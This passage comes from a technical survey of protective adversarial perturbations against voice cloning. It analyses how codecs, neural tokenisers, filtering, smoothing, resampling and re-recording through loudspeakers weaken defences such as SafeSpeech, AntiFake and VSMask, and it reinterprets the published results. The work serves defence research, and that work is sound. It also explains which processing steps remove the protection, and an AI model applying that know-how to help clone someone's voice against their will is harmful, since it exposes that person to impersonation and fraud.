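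Once an encoder sets a coefficient to zero, no later pass can restore what was in it. If a protected recording goes through one pass at 32 kbit/s and three at 256 kbit/s, the 32 kbit/s pass probably causes most of the loss. Re-encoding the recording at a high bitrate afterwards only makes the file larger. For the defender, the harshest pass matters more than the number of passes.

Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads recordings from sites such as YouTube or Facebook, but they test transformations one at a time rather than as a full upload chain. *E2E-VGuard* also tests transformations individually in its table. Simulating a single codec misses interactions between steps. For example, a resampler may remove the highest frequencies, which leaves a low-bitrate encoder more bits for the rest. Platforms also change their settings without notice, choose the bitrate based on the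 listener's connection, and may run noise reduction before encoding, so even a test on a real platform shows only what happened to one upload on one day.

E2E-VGuard tested protected recordings on commercial voice-cloning services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, but not on social platforms. The mean SIM of the clones fell from 0.689 for unprotected recordings to 0.203 for protected ones, so the perturbation survived whatever processing these companies apply to incoming audio. The result may not hold for messaging apps, because they have good reason to save bandwidth, whereas cloning services have good reason to preserve the details of a voice.

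### Neural codecs and cloning from tokens

A neural codec replaces the filters and the hand-designed masking model with trained networks. Its encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, typically tens per second. It compares each vector with a codebook, a learned list of perhaps 1,024 vectors, and transmits only the nearest entry's number, called a token. A decoder network rebuilds the sound from the tokens.

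One codebook is too coarse for good audio, so many codecs use several in sequence, each encoding what the previous ones left over. With 75 vectors per second, eight codebooks and 10 bits per token, the bitrate is 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits per second, less than a twentieth of a 128 kbit/s MP3.

As a one-dimensional example, let the first codebook contain 0, 4 and 8, and the second −1, 0 and 1. A value of 3.4 is closest to 4 in the first codebook, and the remainder of −0.6 is closest to −1 in the second, so the decoder reconstructs 4 − 1 = 3. A perturbation of 0.05 gives 3.45, which produces the same two tokens. A perturbation of 0.2 gives 3.6, which still selects 4 but leaves −0.4, so the second token changes from −1 to 0 and the decoder reconstructs 4. Small perturbations thus tend to change the later, finer tokens first, and it usually takes a larger perturbation to change the coarse ones.

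It is hard to predict whether a neural codec damages a perturbation more than MP3 does. The codec has learned to reproduce speech from very few bits, so a faint pattern unlike anything in speech may match no entry in its codebook and be lost. But the encoder is itself a neural network, the kind of system these perturbations exploit, so a tiny change in the waveform may change the encoder's vectors a lot.

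Many cloning models provide indirect evidence, because they convert the reference recording into tokens themselves. Jin and colleagues class six of the 18 models in their benchmark as working with codec or speech tokens, FishSpeech and Spark-TTS among them. VALL-E X is a clear case. It is a language model over codec tokens that continues the token sequence of the reference recording, with no separate speaker encoder. A perturbation that does not change the tokens cannot have any effect on it. In the zero-shot tests in E2E-VGuard, protection did work on all three of these models:

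| Cloning model | SIM, clean | SIM, AntiFake | SIM, E2E-VGuard (untargeted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E X | 0.519 | 0.249 | 0.175 |
| FishSpeech | 0.497 | 0.178 | 0.127 |
| Spark-TTS | 0.666 | 0.243 | 0.174 |
| F5-TTS, which uses no tokens | 0.676 | 0.282 | 0.053 |

The AntiFake column is more informative because Yu and colleagues optimised AntiFake against four speaker encoders and no audio tokeniser. It reduced similarity about as much on the token-based models as on F5-TTS, which works from a spectrogram. It also made VALL-E X's output almost unintelligible, with a WER of 96.5% against 14.5% for clean speech, while the clones from F5-TTS stayed as clear as before. Wrong tokens in the reference may disrupt everything the language model generates after them. Errors in the automatic transcript of the reference could also contribute.

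The same holds for fine-tuning. When the two sizes of Llasa, a language model that generates speech tokens, were trained on clean recordings, their clones had WERs of 3% and 7% and a SIM of 0.643 for both. When they were trained on recordings protected by the untargeted version of E2E-VGuard, the WERs rose to 75% and 80% and the SIM values fell to 0.155 and 0.134.

All of these results involve only the cloning model's own tokeniser. A neural codec earlier in the chain, such as one in a calling app, would be a separate step, and the cloning model would receive audio already rebuilt by that codec's decoder. Pal and colleagues describe neural compression as an unsolved problem for protective perturbations, and note that audio watermarks, which are also small added signals, frequently fail under modern neural processing. If both stages used the same tokeniser, the second would probably produce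 many of the same tokens, including the altered ones. If the tokenisers differed, a shift just large enough to change a token in one could easily leave the other's tokens unchanged.

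## Resampling, filtering and requantisation

Resampling, filtering, smoothing and requantisation mostly apply one rule to the whole recording, so their effect on a perturbation is easier to work out than that of a lossy codec, which adapts to the sound in every block. Editing programs often resample and requantise on export without the user thinking about it.

### What each operation removes

A recording with 44,100 samples per second can hold frequencies up to 22.05 kHz, half the sampling rate. To convert it to 16 kHz, software filters out everything above 8 kHz and computes new samples from what is left. Without the filter, frequencies above 8 kHz would reappear below it, so a 10 kHz tone would turn up at 6 kHz. If a defender computes a perturbation at 16 kHz and converts the protected file up to 44.1 kHz for publication, the perturbation has nothing above 8 kHz, so converting the file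 back to 16 kHz leaves it practically intact.

A perturbation computed at 44.1 kHz can have content above 8 kHz, all of which is lost when the file is converted to 16 kHz. Resampling weakens the protection only when the file passes through a lower rate than the one the cloning system uses, so this loss doesn't matter if the system also works at 16 kHz. The LibriTTS recordings in the SafeSpeech tests are sampled at 24 kHz, so a perturbation on them can extend to 12 kHz, and resampling to 16 kHz and back would remove the top third of that range. Another common test resamples to 8 kHz and back, which removes everything above 4 kHz.

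A low-pass filter also removes high frequencies, and a band-pass filter keeps only a chosen range. Both are normally linear, which means that for a filter F

F(x + d) = F(x) + F(d).

Within any narrow band, a filter reduces the speech x and the perturbation d by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Filtering therefore weakens protection only if the bands it removes mattered more to the perturbation's effect than to the speaker's identity.

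Some filters reduce a frequency range without removing it. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) lowers everything below 0.1C and above 1.5C by 30 dB, where C is the recording's median spectral centroid, roughly the centre of gravity of its spectrum. If C is 1,500 Hz, frequencies from 150 to 2,250 Hz are unchanged, and those outside that range keep about 3% of their amplitude. This affects a speaker encoder less than the 30 dB figure suggests if the encoder takes the logarithm of the spectrogram, because the reduction becomes a constant offset and the perturbation's relative changes remain as large as before.

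Smoothing replaces each sample with a summary of its neighbourhood. Averaging three samples, y_n = (x_(n−1) + x_n + x_(n+1)) / 3, multiplies a component at frequency f by

H(f) = (1 + 2 cos(2πf / f_s)) / 3,

where f_s is the sampling rate. At 16 kHz, this keeps 95% of the amplitude at 1 kHz, 80% at 2 kHz, a third at 4 kHz and nothing at about 5.3 kHz. Averaging is in effect a crude low-pass filter.

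Median smoothing takes the middle value of the three samples instead, and it isn't linear. It leaves a steadily rising or falling stretch alone and changes only peaks and dips. Suppose the speech rises through 0.100, 0.102, 0.104 and 0.106 while the perturbation alternates between +0.010 and −0.010. The protected samples are 0.110, 0.092, 0.114 and 0.096. Median smoothing changes the second to 0.110 and the third to 0.096, so the perturbation in those two samples goes from −0.010 and +0.010 to +0.008 and −0.008. A pattern that alternates this fast keeps most of its size but reverses its sign. If the cloning model responds roughly linearly, the pattern now pushes the speaker embedding in the direction opposite to the one the defender chose.

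Requantisation rounds each sample to a coarser set of values. With 8 bits there are 256 values between −1 and 1, so the step is 0.0078 and the error is at most 0.0039. SafeSpeech's budget of 0.0314 is four steps, large enough to survive even in silence. A perturbation with VoiceCloak's limit of 0.002 would vanish in digital silence, because every sample would round to zero. Elsewhere it would survive with added noise, with the speech acting as dither as it does in a codec. Audio files today usually have at least 16 bits, where the step is about a thousandth of SafeSpeech's budget, so ordinary requantisation does almost no damage to the perturbation.

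### Three defences after simple processing

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) made several of these operations standard tests by using them to detect adversarial examples against speech recognisers. Mild processing should leave a genuine recording's transcript unchanged, but it tends to remove the false transcript from an adversarial one. Attackers who took the processing into account needed a larger perturbation to get past downsampling than to get past quantisation or filtering.

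Fan and colleagues ran protected reference recordings through these operations and through four more from SpeakerGuard, a similar collection for speaker recognition. The table shows the average SVA of the resulting clones, first for the x-vector and then the d-vector verifier. AttackVC and VoiceGuard have results for five cloning models, and AntiFake for six.

| Operation | AttackVC | VoiceGuard | AntiFake |
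|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.108 / 0.108 | 0.036 / 0.039 | 0.152 / 0.164 |
| Quantisation | 0.124 / 0.156 | 0.056 / 0.048 | 0.160 / 0.168 |
| Downsampling | 0.240 / 0.228 | 0.124 / 0.072 | 0.141 / 0.116 |
| Frequency filtering | 0.304 / 0.180 | 0.162 / 0.087 | 0.198 / 0.131 |
| Low-pass filter | 0.175 / 0.202 | 0.095 / 0.057 | 0.160 / 0.188 |
| Band-pass filter | 0.171 / 0.079 | 0.107 / 0.043 | 0.134 / 0.054 |
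| Average smoothing | 0.220 / 0.248 | 0.137 / 0.098 | 0.156 / 0.171 |
| Median smoothing | 0.308 / 0.334 | 0.169 / 0.122 | 0.187 / 0.181 |

Fan and colleagues report averages across all defences of 0.043 to 0.222 and conclude that these methods have limited effect. The upper figure is the x-vector result for frequency filtering, about twice the 0.10 for unprocessed protected recordings. The lower figure comes from a diffusion-based method, which is not a simple transformation. Linear predictive coding, at 0.026, falls below the stated range. For the seven operations in the table, the overall averages range from 0.058 to 0.222.

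The defences behind these averages differ widely. Frequency filtering raised AttackVC's x-vector average from 0.108 to 0.304, but AntiFake's only from 0.152 to 0.198. AntiFake's average before filtering is higher only because of OpenVoice and SeedVC. On the four cloning models whose encoders AntiFake covers, filtering raised acceptance from 0.035 to 0.085 for AntiFake and from 0.135 to 0.379 for AttackVC. AntiFake seems to withstand filtering better, perhaps because a pattern that has to mislead four encoders can't depend on one narrow band. It may also have had a larger margin before filtering, since Fan and colleagues adjusted AttackVC only until it brought SVA below 20%.

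The cloning model matters just as much. After frequency filtering, the x-vector verifier accepted 66.3% of DiffVC clones from AttackVC-protected speech, up from 17.3%. The recovered share is at least (0.663 − 0.173) / (1 − 0.173), or 59%. For OpenVoice, the same filter raised acceptance only from zero to 2.9%, while median smoothing raised it to 37.5%. AttackVC's perturbations for different cloning models evidently depend on different features of the signal. An average over five models is therefore a poor predictor of how well protection survives against the particular model an attacker uses.

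The two verifiers also give different results for frequency filtering. With the d-vector verifier, acceptance of the DiffVC clones rose only from 28.2% to 47.6%. Median smoothing is the only operation that roughly tripled AttackVC's average with both verifiers. This is consistent with its ability to reverse a fast pattern, although Fan and colleagues did not examine the cause.

### Lost voice or surviving perturbation

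Fan and colleagues suggest that simple operations restore so little cloning because they can't tell the perturbation from the speech. Low-pass filters, band-pass filters and downsampling, they write, may remove components that cloning models need to capture the speaker. Even without processed clean speech, their table holds part of the answer, in the results for AntiFake with the two cloning models it does not cover:

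| Operation | OpenVoice | SeedVC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 / 0.405 | 0.331 / 0.455 |
| Low-pass filter | 0.452 / 0.483 | 0.347 / 0.528 |
| Downsampling | 0.240 / 0.259 | 0.266 / 0.309 |
| Band-pass filter | 0.221 / 0.078 | 0.282 / 0.138 |

Acceptance was high enough to fall in this case, and it did after downsampling and band-pass filtering, most clearly with the d-vector verifier. The most likely cause is damage to the voice, as with linear predictive coding. This explanation does not hold for the low-pass filter, after which all four scores were slightly higher, though by amounts within sampling error.

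The filter settings may explain this. The low-pass filter cuts gradually above 4 kHz, so some sound in that range remains. Downsampling to 8 kHz would remove all of it. The band-pass filter has the same upper cutoff but also removes sound below 300 Hz, where the fundamental frequency of most speaking voices lies. Judging by the d-vector scores, losing the bottom of the spectrum impairs these two cloning models more than losing part of the top.

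For some other combinations, one defence can stand in for the missing control of another, because all three protected the same sentences. After frequency filtering, 66.3% of DiffVC clones passed when AttackVC had protected the recording. Filtered clean speech should do at least as well, since a perturbation is unlikely to make cloning easier. When AntiFake had protected the recording, only 20.2% passed after the same filter, up from 2.9%. Damage from the filter can't explain a result that low, so most of AntiFake's effect must have survived. The recovered share lies between these two values:

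(0.202 − 0.029) / (1 − 0.029) = 0.18

(0.202 − 0.029) / (0.663 − 0.029) = 0.27

The lower value applies if every clone from filtered clean speech would pass, and the upper value applies if no more would pass than with AttackVC. Sampling error widens the interval somewhat. With the d-vector verifier, acceptance rose only from 0.040 to 0.048, and the corresponding upper limit is about 2%.

With OpenVoice, the roles of AntiFake and AttackVC are reversed. After frequency filtering, 39.0% of clones from AntiFake-protected speech passed, so the filtered speech still carried enough of the voice for cloning. Only 2.9% passed with AttackVC, so the filter recovered at most about 7% of the cloning success that AttackVC had removed. By the same reasoning, quantisation recovered at most about 2%. These are among the table's clearest cases of a perturbation surviving an operation.

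The method fails when all three defences score low, as they do for YourTTS after frequency filtering, with x-vector results of 0.059, 0.042 and 0.050. All three perturbations may have survived, or the filtered recordings may no longer have supported a convincing clone.

In *SceneGuard*, Sang and Liu (2025) interpret a similar drop as enhanced protection. Their defence mixes speech with audible background sound from places such as airports and parks, at 10 to 20 dB below the speech. The protected recordings' SIM with the clean originals fell from 0.937 to 0.704 after a low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz, and to 0.688 after downsampling to 8 kHz. Sang and Liu argue that these operations remove high-frequency speaker detail but leave the noise in place.

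But the test measured SIM on the protected recordings and included no clones and no filtered clean speech for comparison. The noise alone lowered SIM by 0.063, and the low-pass filter lowered it by another 0.233. Filtering would probably have caused much of that second drop in an unprotected recording too. The test supports the claim that narrow bandwidth removes speaker cues, at least those that the ECAPA-TDNN encoder uses, but it is poor evidence that the noise protects better after filtering. Even the lowest SIM, 0.688, is far above the 0.25 threshold for this encoder.

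### Fine-tuning on processed speech

Zhang and colleagues tested four of these operations in the same way as MP3, by fine-tuning BERT-VITS2 on the processed recordings:

| Operation | SIM of clones | WER (%) | Mel-cepstral distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.204 | 99.6 | 14.8 |
| Resampling | 0.168 | 96.8 | 14.4 |
| Quantisation | 0.238 | 91.4 | 14.5 |
| Frequency filtering | 0.227 | 97.3 | 13.2 |
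| Low-pass filter | 0.252 | 98.1 | 14.0 |

All four changes in SIM are smaller than the 0.055 by which SPEC's own score varies between parts of the paper. The low-pass result exceeds the 0.25 threshold for successful cloning by only 0.002, which is too small to be meaningful given that variation. Relative to unprocessed clean speech, which scores 0.604, low-pass filtering recovered 12% of the lost similarity, quantisation 9% and frequency filtering 6%, while resampling lowered similarity further.

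These four rows give little support to Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the protection holds partly because such operations degrade the speech. Degraded speech should raise WER and mel-cepstral distortion, but both fell slightly every time, so the clones became marginally clearer. Only the lower SIM after resampling suggests degradation, and it could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues also tested a change of speed, which lowered SIM to 0.106. Their explanation is more convincing there, because a model trained on speech at the wrong speed learns an altered voice with or without a perturbation.

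The paper gives no cut-off frequencies or bit depths, so the loss from processing alone is hard to estimate, but a rough limit is possible for quantisation. If the quantisation used 8 bits, as in Xu's test, its rounding error would be well below the random noise that lowered SIM to 0.472. Quantised clean speech should then score at least 0.472, so the recovered share would be at most (0.238 − 0.204) / (0.472 − 0.204), or 13%, and damage to the voice could account for only a small part of the result.

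There is no such limit for the filters, but they would have to damage clean speech severely to change the conclusion. If low-pass filtering had recovered half of what was recoverable, filtered clean speech would have to score only 0.300, half the score of unfiltered speech. A gentle filter would probably not lower the score that much, although one with a very low cut-off might.

### A perturbation hidden under the masking threshold

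Xu's defence adds less noise to the recording than AntiFake and VoiceGuard do, so its survival is a harder test. It changes the spectrogram's magnitudes and, after each step, clamps them to limits derived from the masking threshold. An audible component can change by at most 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, while an inaudible one can rise as far as the threshold or fall to zero.

The test used 500 recordings from 100 speakers, all at 16 kHz, and the voice conversion system FreeVC, whose encoder the defence had optimised against. Xu reports the share of clones that an ECAPA-TDNN verifier rejected:

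| Operation | Rejected | Accepted, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 6 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 99.6% | 2 |
| Down to 8 kHz and back | 96.2% | 19 |
| Frequency filtering, 30 dB | 91.6% | 42 |

The improvement after quantisation is a difference of only four recordings and is probably due to chance. Of the three operations, filtering weakened the protection most, as it did in AntiFake's original tests.

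Xu did not process clean speech either, but the results are less ambiguous than most. When Xu tried AntiFake on FreeVC with a heavy penalty on audible noise, which left almost no protection, the same verifier accepted about 97% of the clones. If 97% is used as the clean score, filtering recovered about 8% of the lost cloning performance, and resampling to 8 kHz and back recovered about 3%. For filtering to have recovered half the loss, the verifier would have to accept only about 16% of clones made from filtered clean speech. In Fan and colleagues' tests, 66% of the DiffVC clones made from filtered speech were acceptable even though the speech carried AttackVC's perturbation, but their filter settings may have differed.

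However, FreeVC was a favourable test case for the protection. Before any processing, the same verifier rejected only 65.6% of clones made with TriAAN-VC, another voice conversion system, and Xu did not test how well that weaker protection survives processing.

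## Playback through loudspeakers and re-recording

A recording can also reach a cloning system through the air. For example, someone might film a laptop screen with a phone, or use a phone to record a call on loudspeaker, and clone the voice from the result. The recording again loses part of its frequency range, and it also picks up echoes and other sounds in the room, which file conversion does not add. Few researchers have tested protective perturbations this way. The clearest tests concern a different situation, in which a device plays protective sound while a person speaks.

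### From loudspeaker to recording

When a protected recording x + d plays in a room, a phone nearby records

y = G · [ m * ( r * s * (x + d) + n ) ]

Here s, r and m are the impulse responses of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, n is background noise, and G is the gain that the phone applies. An impulse response is the output that a single click would produce. The sign * stands for convolution, which replaces every sample with a scaled copy of the impulse response and adds up the copies. The three responses can be merged into one, h, which acts on speech and perturbation alike:

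y = G · ( h * x + h * d + m * n )

Suppose a perturbation alternates between +0.010 and −0.010 from sample to sample, and the room adds a single echo half as strong as the direct sound. An echo that arrives one sample late partly cancels the perturbation, reducing its amplitude to 0.005, while one that arrives two samples late increases it to 0.015. A real room has thousands of echoes with different delays, so it strengthens some frequencies and nearly cancels others.

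The signal first passes through a loudspeaker, and those in phones and laptops produce little sound below a few hundred hertz. VocalCrypt's jamming signal, which lies between 20 and 770 Hz, would therefore lose much of its range. At high volume, a small loudspeaker also distorts the signal, so the equation no longer holds exactly. This distortion comes mainly from the speech, which is much louder than the perturbation, and adds new frequencies on top of the perturbation.

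Echoes that arrive within a few milliseconds act like a filter and leave the ratio of speech to perturbation at each frequency unchanged. Later echoes overlap the sounds that follow, so the tail of a loud vowel can cover the perturbation in a quiet consonant. In a living room of 50 cubic metres where sound takes half a second to fall by 60 dB, the echoes together are about as loud as the direct sound 0.6 m from the loudspeaker. About a quarter of their energy arrives more than 50 milliseconds late, which puts these late echoes 6 dB below the direct speech. SafeSpeech's perturbation, with its usual limits on audible noise, is 17.8 dB below the speech.

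Background noise can also be louder than the perturbation. If the speech reaches the phone at 60 dBA (decibels weighted to match human hearing) and the room noise is 40 dBA, SafeSpeech's perturbation would arrive at about 42 dBA, just above the noise. VoiceCloak's perturbation, which is 33.5 dB below the speech, would arrive at 26.5 dBA, well below the noise.

The last stage is the microphone and its software. Automatic gain control turns quiet passages up and loud ones down. This does not change the ratio of speech to perturbation at any given moment, but it raises the room noise during pauses. Many phones also suppress noise, which can damage the perturbation more.

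### Why timing matters

Noise alone does not necessarily defeat a perturbation. By the linear estimate used earlier for codecs, a perturbation can be fainter than the noise and still have a larger effect, because each of its samples has the sign that helps the defender. VoiceCloak's perturbation, at 13.5 dB below the room noise, would still have about 27 times the effect of the noise over one second of audio if all the signs stayed correct.

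Perturbations that depend on exact sample alignment are the most fragile kind in a room, because a change in timing can make their signs wrong. At a 16 kHz sampling rate, one cycle of a 1 kHz tone lasts 16 samples. If the tone shifts by eight samples from the pattern the gradient calls for, every sign is reversed and the perturbation pushes the wrong way. If it shifts by four, the effects cancel out. For a 4 kHz tone, a shift of two samples reverses every sign.

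When a protected file plays, the speech and the perturbation leave the same loudspeaker and travel the same paths, so they stay aligned with each other. But both shift relative to the cloning system's analysis frames. If a speaker encoder starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples, a delay of 160 samples makes almost no difference, while a delay of 80 puts the frame boundaries where the defender may never have tested them. Trimming the start of a file has the same effect, so a perturbation that fails for this reason would be fragile even without a loudspeaker.

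### Played files and live protection

In live protection, the person's voice never passes through the loudspeaker. A device plays the perturbation by itself, and the eavesdropper's microphone records a mixture:

y = G · ( h₁ * x + h₂ * d + m * n )

The response h₁ describes the path from the person's mouth to the recording, and h₂ the path from the loudspeaker. The two have different delays and echoes. Sound travels a metre in 2.9 milliseconds, or 47 samples at 16 kHz, so a 17 cm difference in path length inverts a 1 kHz component relative to the speech. The defender doesn't know where the eavesdropper is and cannot correct for this, so the perturbation has to work at almost any alignment with the words.

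The eavesdropper's position also affects how loud the perturbation is relative to the speech. Ignoring echoes, halving the distance to a source raises its level by 6 dB. If an eavesdropper moves from 1 m to 50 cm from the person's mouth while staying 1 m from the loudspeaker, the recorded perturbation is 6 dB fainter relative to the speech. When the speech and perturbation are played from the same file, their ratio is fixed before the sound enters the room.

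The defender can turn up live protection without damaging a published file, because people nearby hear it only as background sound. A good live result is therefore not evidence that a protected file survives playback. Whether live or file protection matters depends on the attacker. Xu assumes an attacker who cannot record the victim directly and has only published speech, so live protection does not apply.

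### VSMask

*VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence for live speech. The usual optimisation needs the whole recording and many iterations, so it can't keep up with someone who is still talking. VSMask instead trains a neural network that takes the last 1.25 seconds of speech and predicts a perturbation for the 0.4 seconds that begin 0.4 seconds later. Each prediction takes about 0.2 seconds to compute. For the first 1.65 seconds, before any prediction is ready, VSMask uses a fixed perturbation optimised to work whatever the person says. Training for one person takes less than five minutes.

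Wang and colleagues ran their main tests digitally, adding the perturbation directly to the audio. They cloned the voices of 60 people with AdaIN-VC, a voice conversion system that the defence had full access to. A verifier accepted between 86% and 93% of the clones made from unprotected speech, depending on the sexes of the two speakers, and none of those made from protected speech. When the team optimised the perturbation against one cloning model and attacked with another, the verifier accepted up to 15.2% of the clones made from protected speech.

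These tests also indicate that a perturbation protects less well when it isn't fitted to the speech. Repeating one fixed perturbation throughout a recording let 8.6% to 12.5% of clones through, even though its amplitude limit was 0.12, compared with 0.10 for VSMask. A fixed perturbation should, however, better tolerate being shifted relative to the speech, because it doesn't depend on the words.

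Ordinary digital processing did not restore cloning. The clones' mean similarity was 0.096 before processing and between 0.073 and 0.082 after resampling, quantisation, conversion to a mel-spectrogram and back, and linear predictive coding. Wang and colleagues attribute this to optimising the perturbation in the mel-spectrogram. That may be right, but they also note that the processing lowered the quality of the clones, and they did not process clean speech for comparison.

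For the physical test, VSMask restricted its perturbation to frequencies between 500 and 4,000 Hz, because other frequencies degrade more easily in the air, and added a filter based on a room impulse response to counter distortion on the way to the microphone. A person then read aloud in a quiet room while a laptop played the perturbation and an iPhone recorded. With the perturbation at 46 dBA, VSMask already misled the cloning model. At 50 dBA, no clones passed verification, whereas most clones from speech masked with white noise at the same level still passed.

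The white noise comparison makes this the best-controlled physical result so far. Cloning still worked with white noise that passed through the same room and phone, so damage from the channel can't explain why VSMask reduced the pass rate to zero. The match is imperfect, because white noise spreads some of its energy above 4,000 Hz, where the perturbation has none. Still, the speech was at about 75 dBA and the perturbation was some 25 dB below it when it blocked every clone, and random noise that faint should have little effect.

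The result comes from one room and one cloning model, AdaIN-VC, for which the team had optimised the defence in its main tests. Wang and colleagues say the impulse-response filter needs redesigning for each new environment. That is a serious limitation for someone who speaks in many places. They report no physical run without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

### SafeSpeech in a room

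In Zhang and colleagues' physical tests, a volunteer read LibriTTS texts aloud for ten minutes per test while a loudspeaker played the perturbation. They present the results as evidence of real-world robustness and explain them by saying that re-recording is just another transformation. But this too was live protection, since they did not play and re-record a protected file.

A laptop recorded about five seconds of the person's voice and sent them to a computer with a graphics card. After noise reduction and loudness normalisation, the computer calculated a perturbation, with the small text-to-speech model MB-iSTFT-VITS as surrogate, and returned it for continuous playback. The two live tests compare as follows:

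| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of protective sound | Laptop, 50 cm from the person | Lenovo BMS09 loudspeaker |
| Recording device | iPhone 13, 1 m from person and laptop | Vivo Android phone, 50 cm away |
| Background noise | 40 dBA | 22 dBA |
| Speech level | About 75 dBA | Not stated |
| Protective sound | 46 dBA effective, 50 dBA blocked all clones | 40 to 50 dBA |
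| Cloning systems | AdaIN-VC | FishSpeech, XTTS, F5-TTS |
| Noise control | White noise | Random noise |

At 40 dBA, the perturbation prevented cloning by FishSpeech and XTTS but not by F5-TTS. At 50 dBA it worked against all three, and FishSpeech clones had a SIM of 0.215, below the threshold of 0.25. The perturbation also did better than random noise. This test was harder than VSMask's in one respect, because none of the three cloning systems was the surrogate.

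When the perturbation was part of the file, F5-TTS had the lowest similarity of the five zero-shot systems and FishSpeech the highest, but in the room F5-TTS was the one that could still clone the voice at 40 dBA. The use of a different surrogate may account for some of this discrepancy, but the discrepancy is still a good reason not to predict live protection from digital scores. FishSpeech's similarity was also lower in the room (0.215) than for a protected file (0.301). The live perturbation may have been louder relative to the speech, or the phone recording may have reduced similarity by itself.

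The first possibility is hard to check without the speech level. Ordinary conversation is around 60 dBA at a metre, or about 66 dBA at 50 cm. At the 50 dBA setting, the perturbation would then be 16 dB below the speech, a little stronger than in a protected file. At 40 dBA, it would be 26 dB below. The room was also far quieter than most homes or offices, at 22 dBA, so the test provides little evidence about a perturbation quieter than the background noise.

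Zhang and colleagues tested alignment separately, without a loudspeaker. They calculated a perturbation from a single clip, then cut or extended it to fit other clips by the same person. After fine-tuning on those clips, MB-iSTFT-VITS produced clones with a WER of 72.5% and a SIM of 0.197. In *SpeechShield*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested random noise on the same model, also with LibriTTS, and got a SIM of 0.49. Much of SafeSpeech's effect therefore survives when the perturbation doesn't match the words, as it must for live protection.

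Speed is a weakness of SafeSpeech, which took 13.9 seconds from receiving the first audio to completing playback, including 10.6 seconds to calculate the perturbation. An eavesdropper who starts recording with the first word gets several seconds of clean speech, which is enough for zero-shot cloning. Zhang and colleagues compare their 14 seconds favourably with the roughly 300 that VSMask needs to train for a new speaker, but VSMask can do that training before the person starts to talk. SafeSpeech could also avoid the gap in protection by preparing a perturbation from an older recording.

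Neither system is a straightforward solution for calls. Wang and colleagues note that mobile devices can cancel sound from their own loudspeakers, and they count this as an advantage because VSMask then won't interfere with voice assistants. The same echo cancellation would probably remove the protective sound from a video call made on the laptop playing it. For calls, it makes more sense to add the perturbation digitally to the outgoing audio. Anyone who then records the call from a loudspeaker is re-recording speech that was perturbed before playback.

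### Two other over-the-air tests

Liu and colleagues used a wider range of equipment than either live study, with four loudspeakers and four microphones, including those built into laptops. They tested three loudspeaker-microphone combinations at distances of 30 to 45 cm and fine-tuned a cloning model on the recordings. Mean WER ranged from 95.8% to 102.2%, and mean SIM from 0.02 to 0.08.

It is unclear whether the perturbation was ever played through the air. According to the equipment description, the team played perturbed voices through the loudspeakers, which would be a real test of whether the protection survives playback. But according to the fuller account of the experiment, they played LibriTTS speech, recorded it and then calculated the perturbation from the recording, to imitate a virtual meeting. That would show only that SpeechShield can protect speech that already contains room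 sound.

The second description seems more likely, judging by the noise levels. The perturbation was louder than the speech, with signal-to-noise ratios of −2.46 to −2.60 dB, almost the same as the −2.53 dB in a purely digital test. If the perturbation had passed through the loudspeakers and microphones, the ratio would probably have varied more with the equipment and distance. Even if the first description is correct, results for a perturbation this loud would be weak evidence of whether one 18 or 30 dB below the speech would survive.

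*SongBsAb* (2024), a defence against software that makes one singer sound like another, also includes an over-the-air evaluation. It allows the perturbation to rise to the masking threshold of the voice or the backing track, whichever is higher. If a stereo file has the voice and the backing track in separate channels, an attacker can copy the voice channel, which contains the perturbation without the music that hides it. Playing the song through a loudspeaker mixes the voice, the perturbation and the backing track. The attacker then has to separate the voice from the music, which may remove part of the perturbation.

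### Simulated rooms and missing controls

Many acoustic experiments simulate the room because simulation is easy and repeatable. The researcher convolves the protected recording with an impulse response, either measured in a real room or calculated for a box-shaped room with reflecting walls. A measured response includes the frequency limits of the loudspeaker and microphone used to measure it. Defenders can also pick simulated rooms at random while they optimise a perturbation.

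Convolution with an impulse response models echoes and lost frequency bands well, and for a quiet file played at moderate volume, the result may be close to a real recording. It leaves out loudspeaker distortion and the phone's gain control and noise suppression, and researchers have to add background noise separately. A fixed impulse response also misses the changes that occur when people move while speaking. Simulating live protection requires two impulse responses, one for the voice and one for the loudspeaker. Applying a single response to the sum of speech and perturbation would keep them perfectly aligned and make the simulated task easier than the real one.

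None of the physical tests described here checks a simulation against a recording of the same set-up. In their table of ten defences, Pal and colleagues list a room impulse response only for VSMask, as one of the transformations it withstands. However, the VSMask team used the response to prepare the perturbation for their one physical test, and they report no separate evaluation in simulated rooms. For another defence, FreeTalk, the table lists noise, time shifts and changes of volume, all of which occur during re-recording, but not echoes.

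A comparison with clean speech is also missing. Wang and colleagues say that an attacker can make a good clone from unmasked speech recorded in their quiet room, which amounts to a control, but they give no score for it in the text. Zhang and colleagues compare with random noise, and Liu and colleagues describe no re-recorded clean speech. For live protection, a comparison with noise played at the same level can largely substitute for one with clean speech, because cloning from the clean voice should work at least as well as cloning from the noisy one.

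For a played file, a control of re-recorded clean speech could change the conclusion. Developers commonly train speaker encoders on speech with artificial echoes and noise so that the encoders recognise a voice in any room. Re-recorded clean speech may therefore clone quite well, while a perturbation computed for a dry digital file was not designed to survive echoes and noise. A high recovered share seems plausible for faint perturbations, but nobody can calculate it from the published scores. The calculation would require clean speech, clean speech with matched noise and protected speech, all played through the same loudspeaker and recorded on the same phone.

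## Denoisers and speech enhancement

Many recordings go through noise reduction before anyone clones a voice from them. Phones and conferencing software suppress background noise automatically, and podcast editors do it by hand. Speech enhancement is processing that removes noise or reverberation from speech, and a denoiser is the type that removes noise. Codecs and room acoustics damage a protective perturbation as a side effect, whereas a denoiser's purpose is to separate speech from whatever is mixed with it, including the perturbation.

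Published results range from most of the protection surviving to almost none. The kind of denoiser explains part of that range, and how researchers measured the clones explains a surprising amount of the rest.

### Spectral gating

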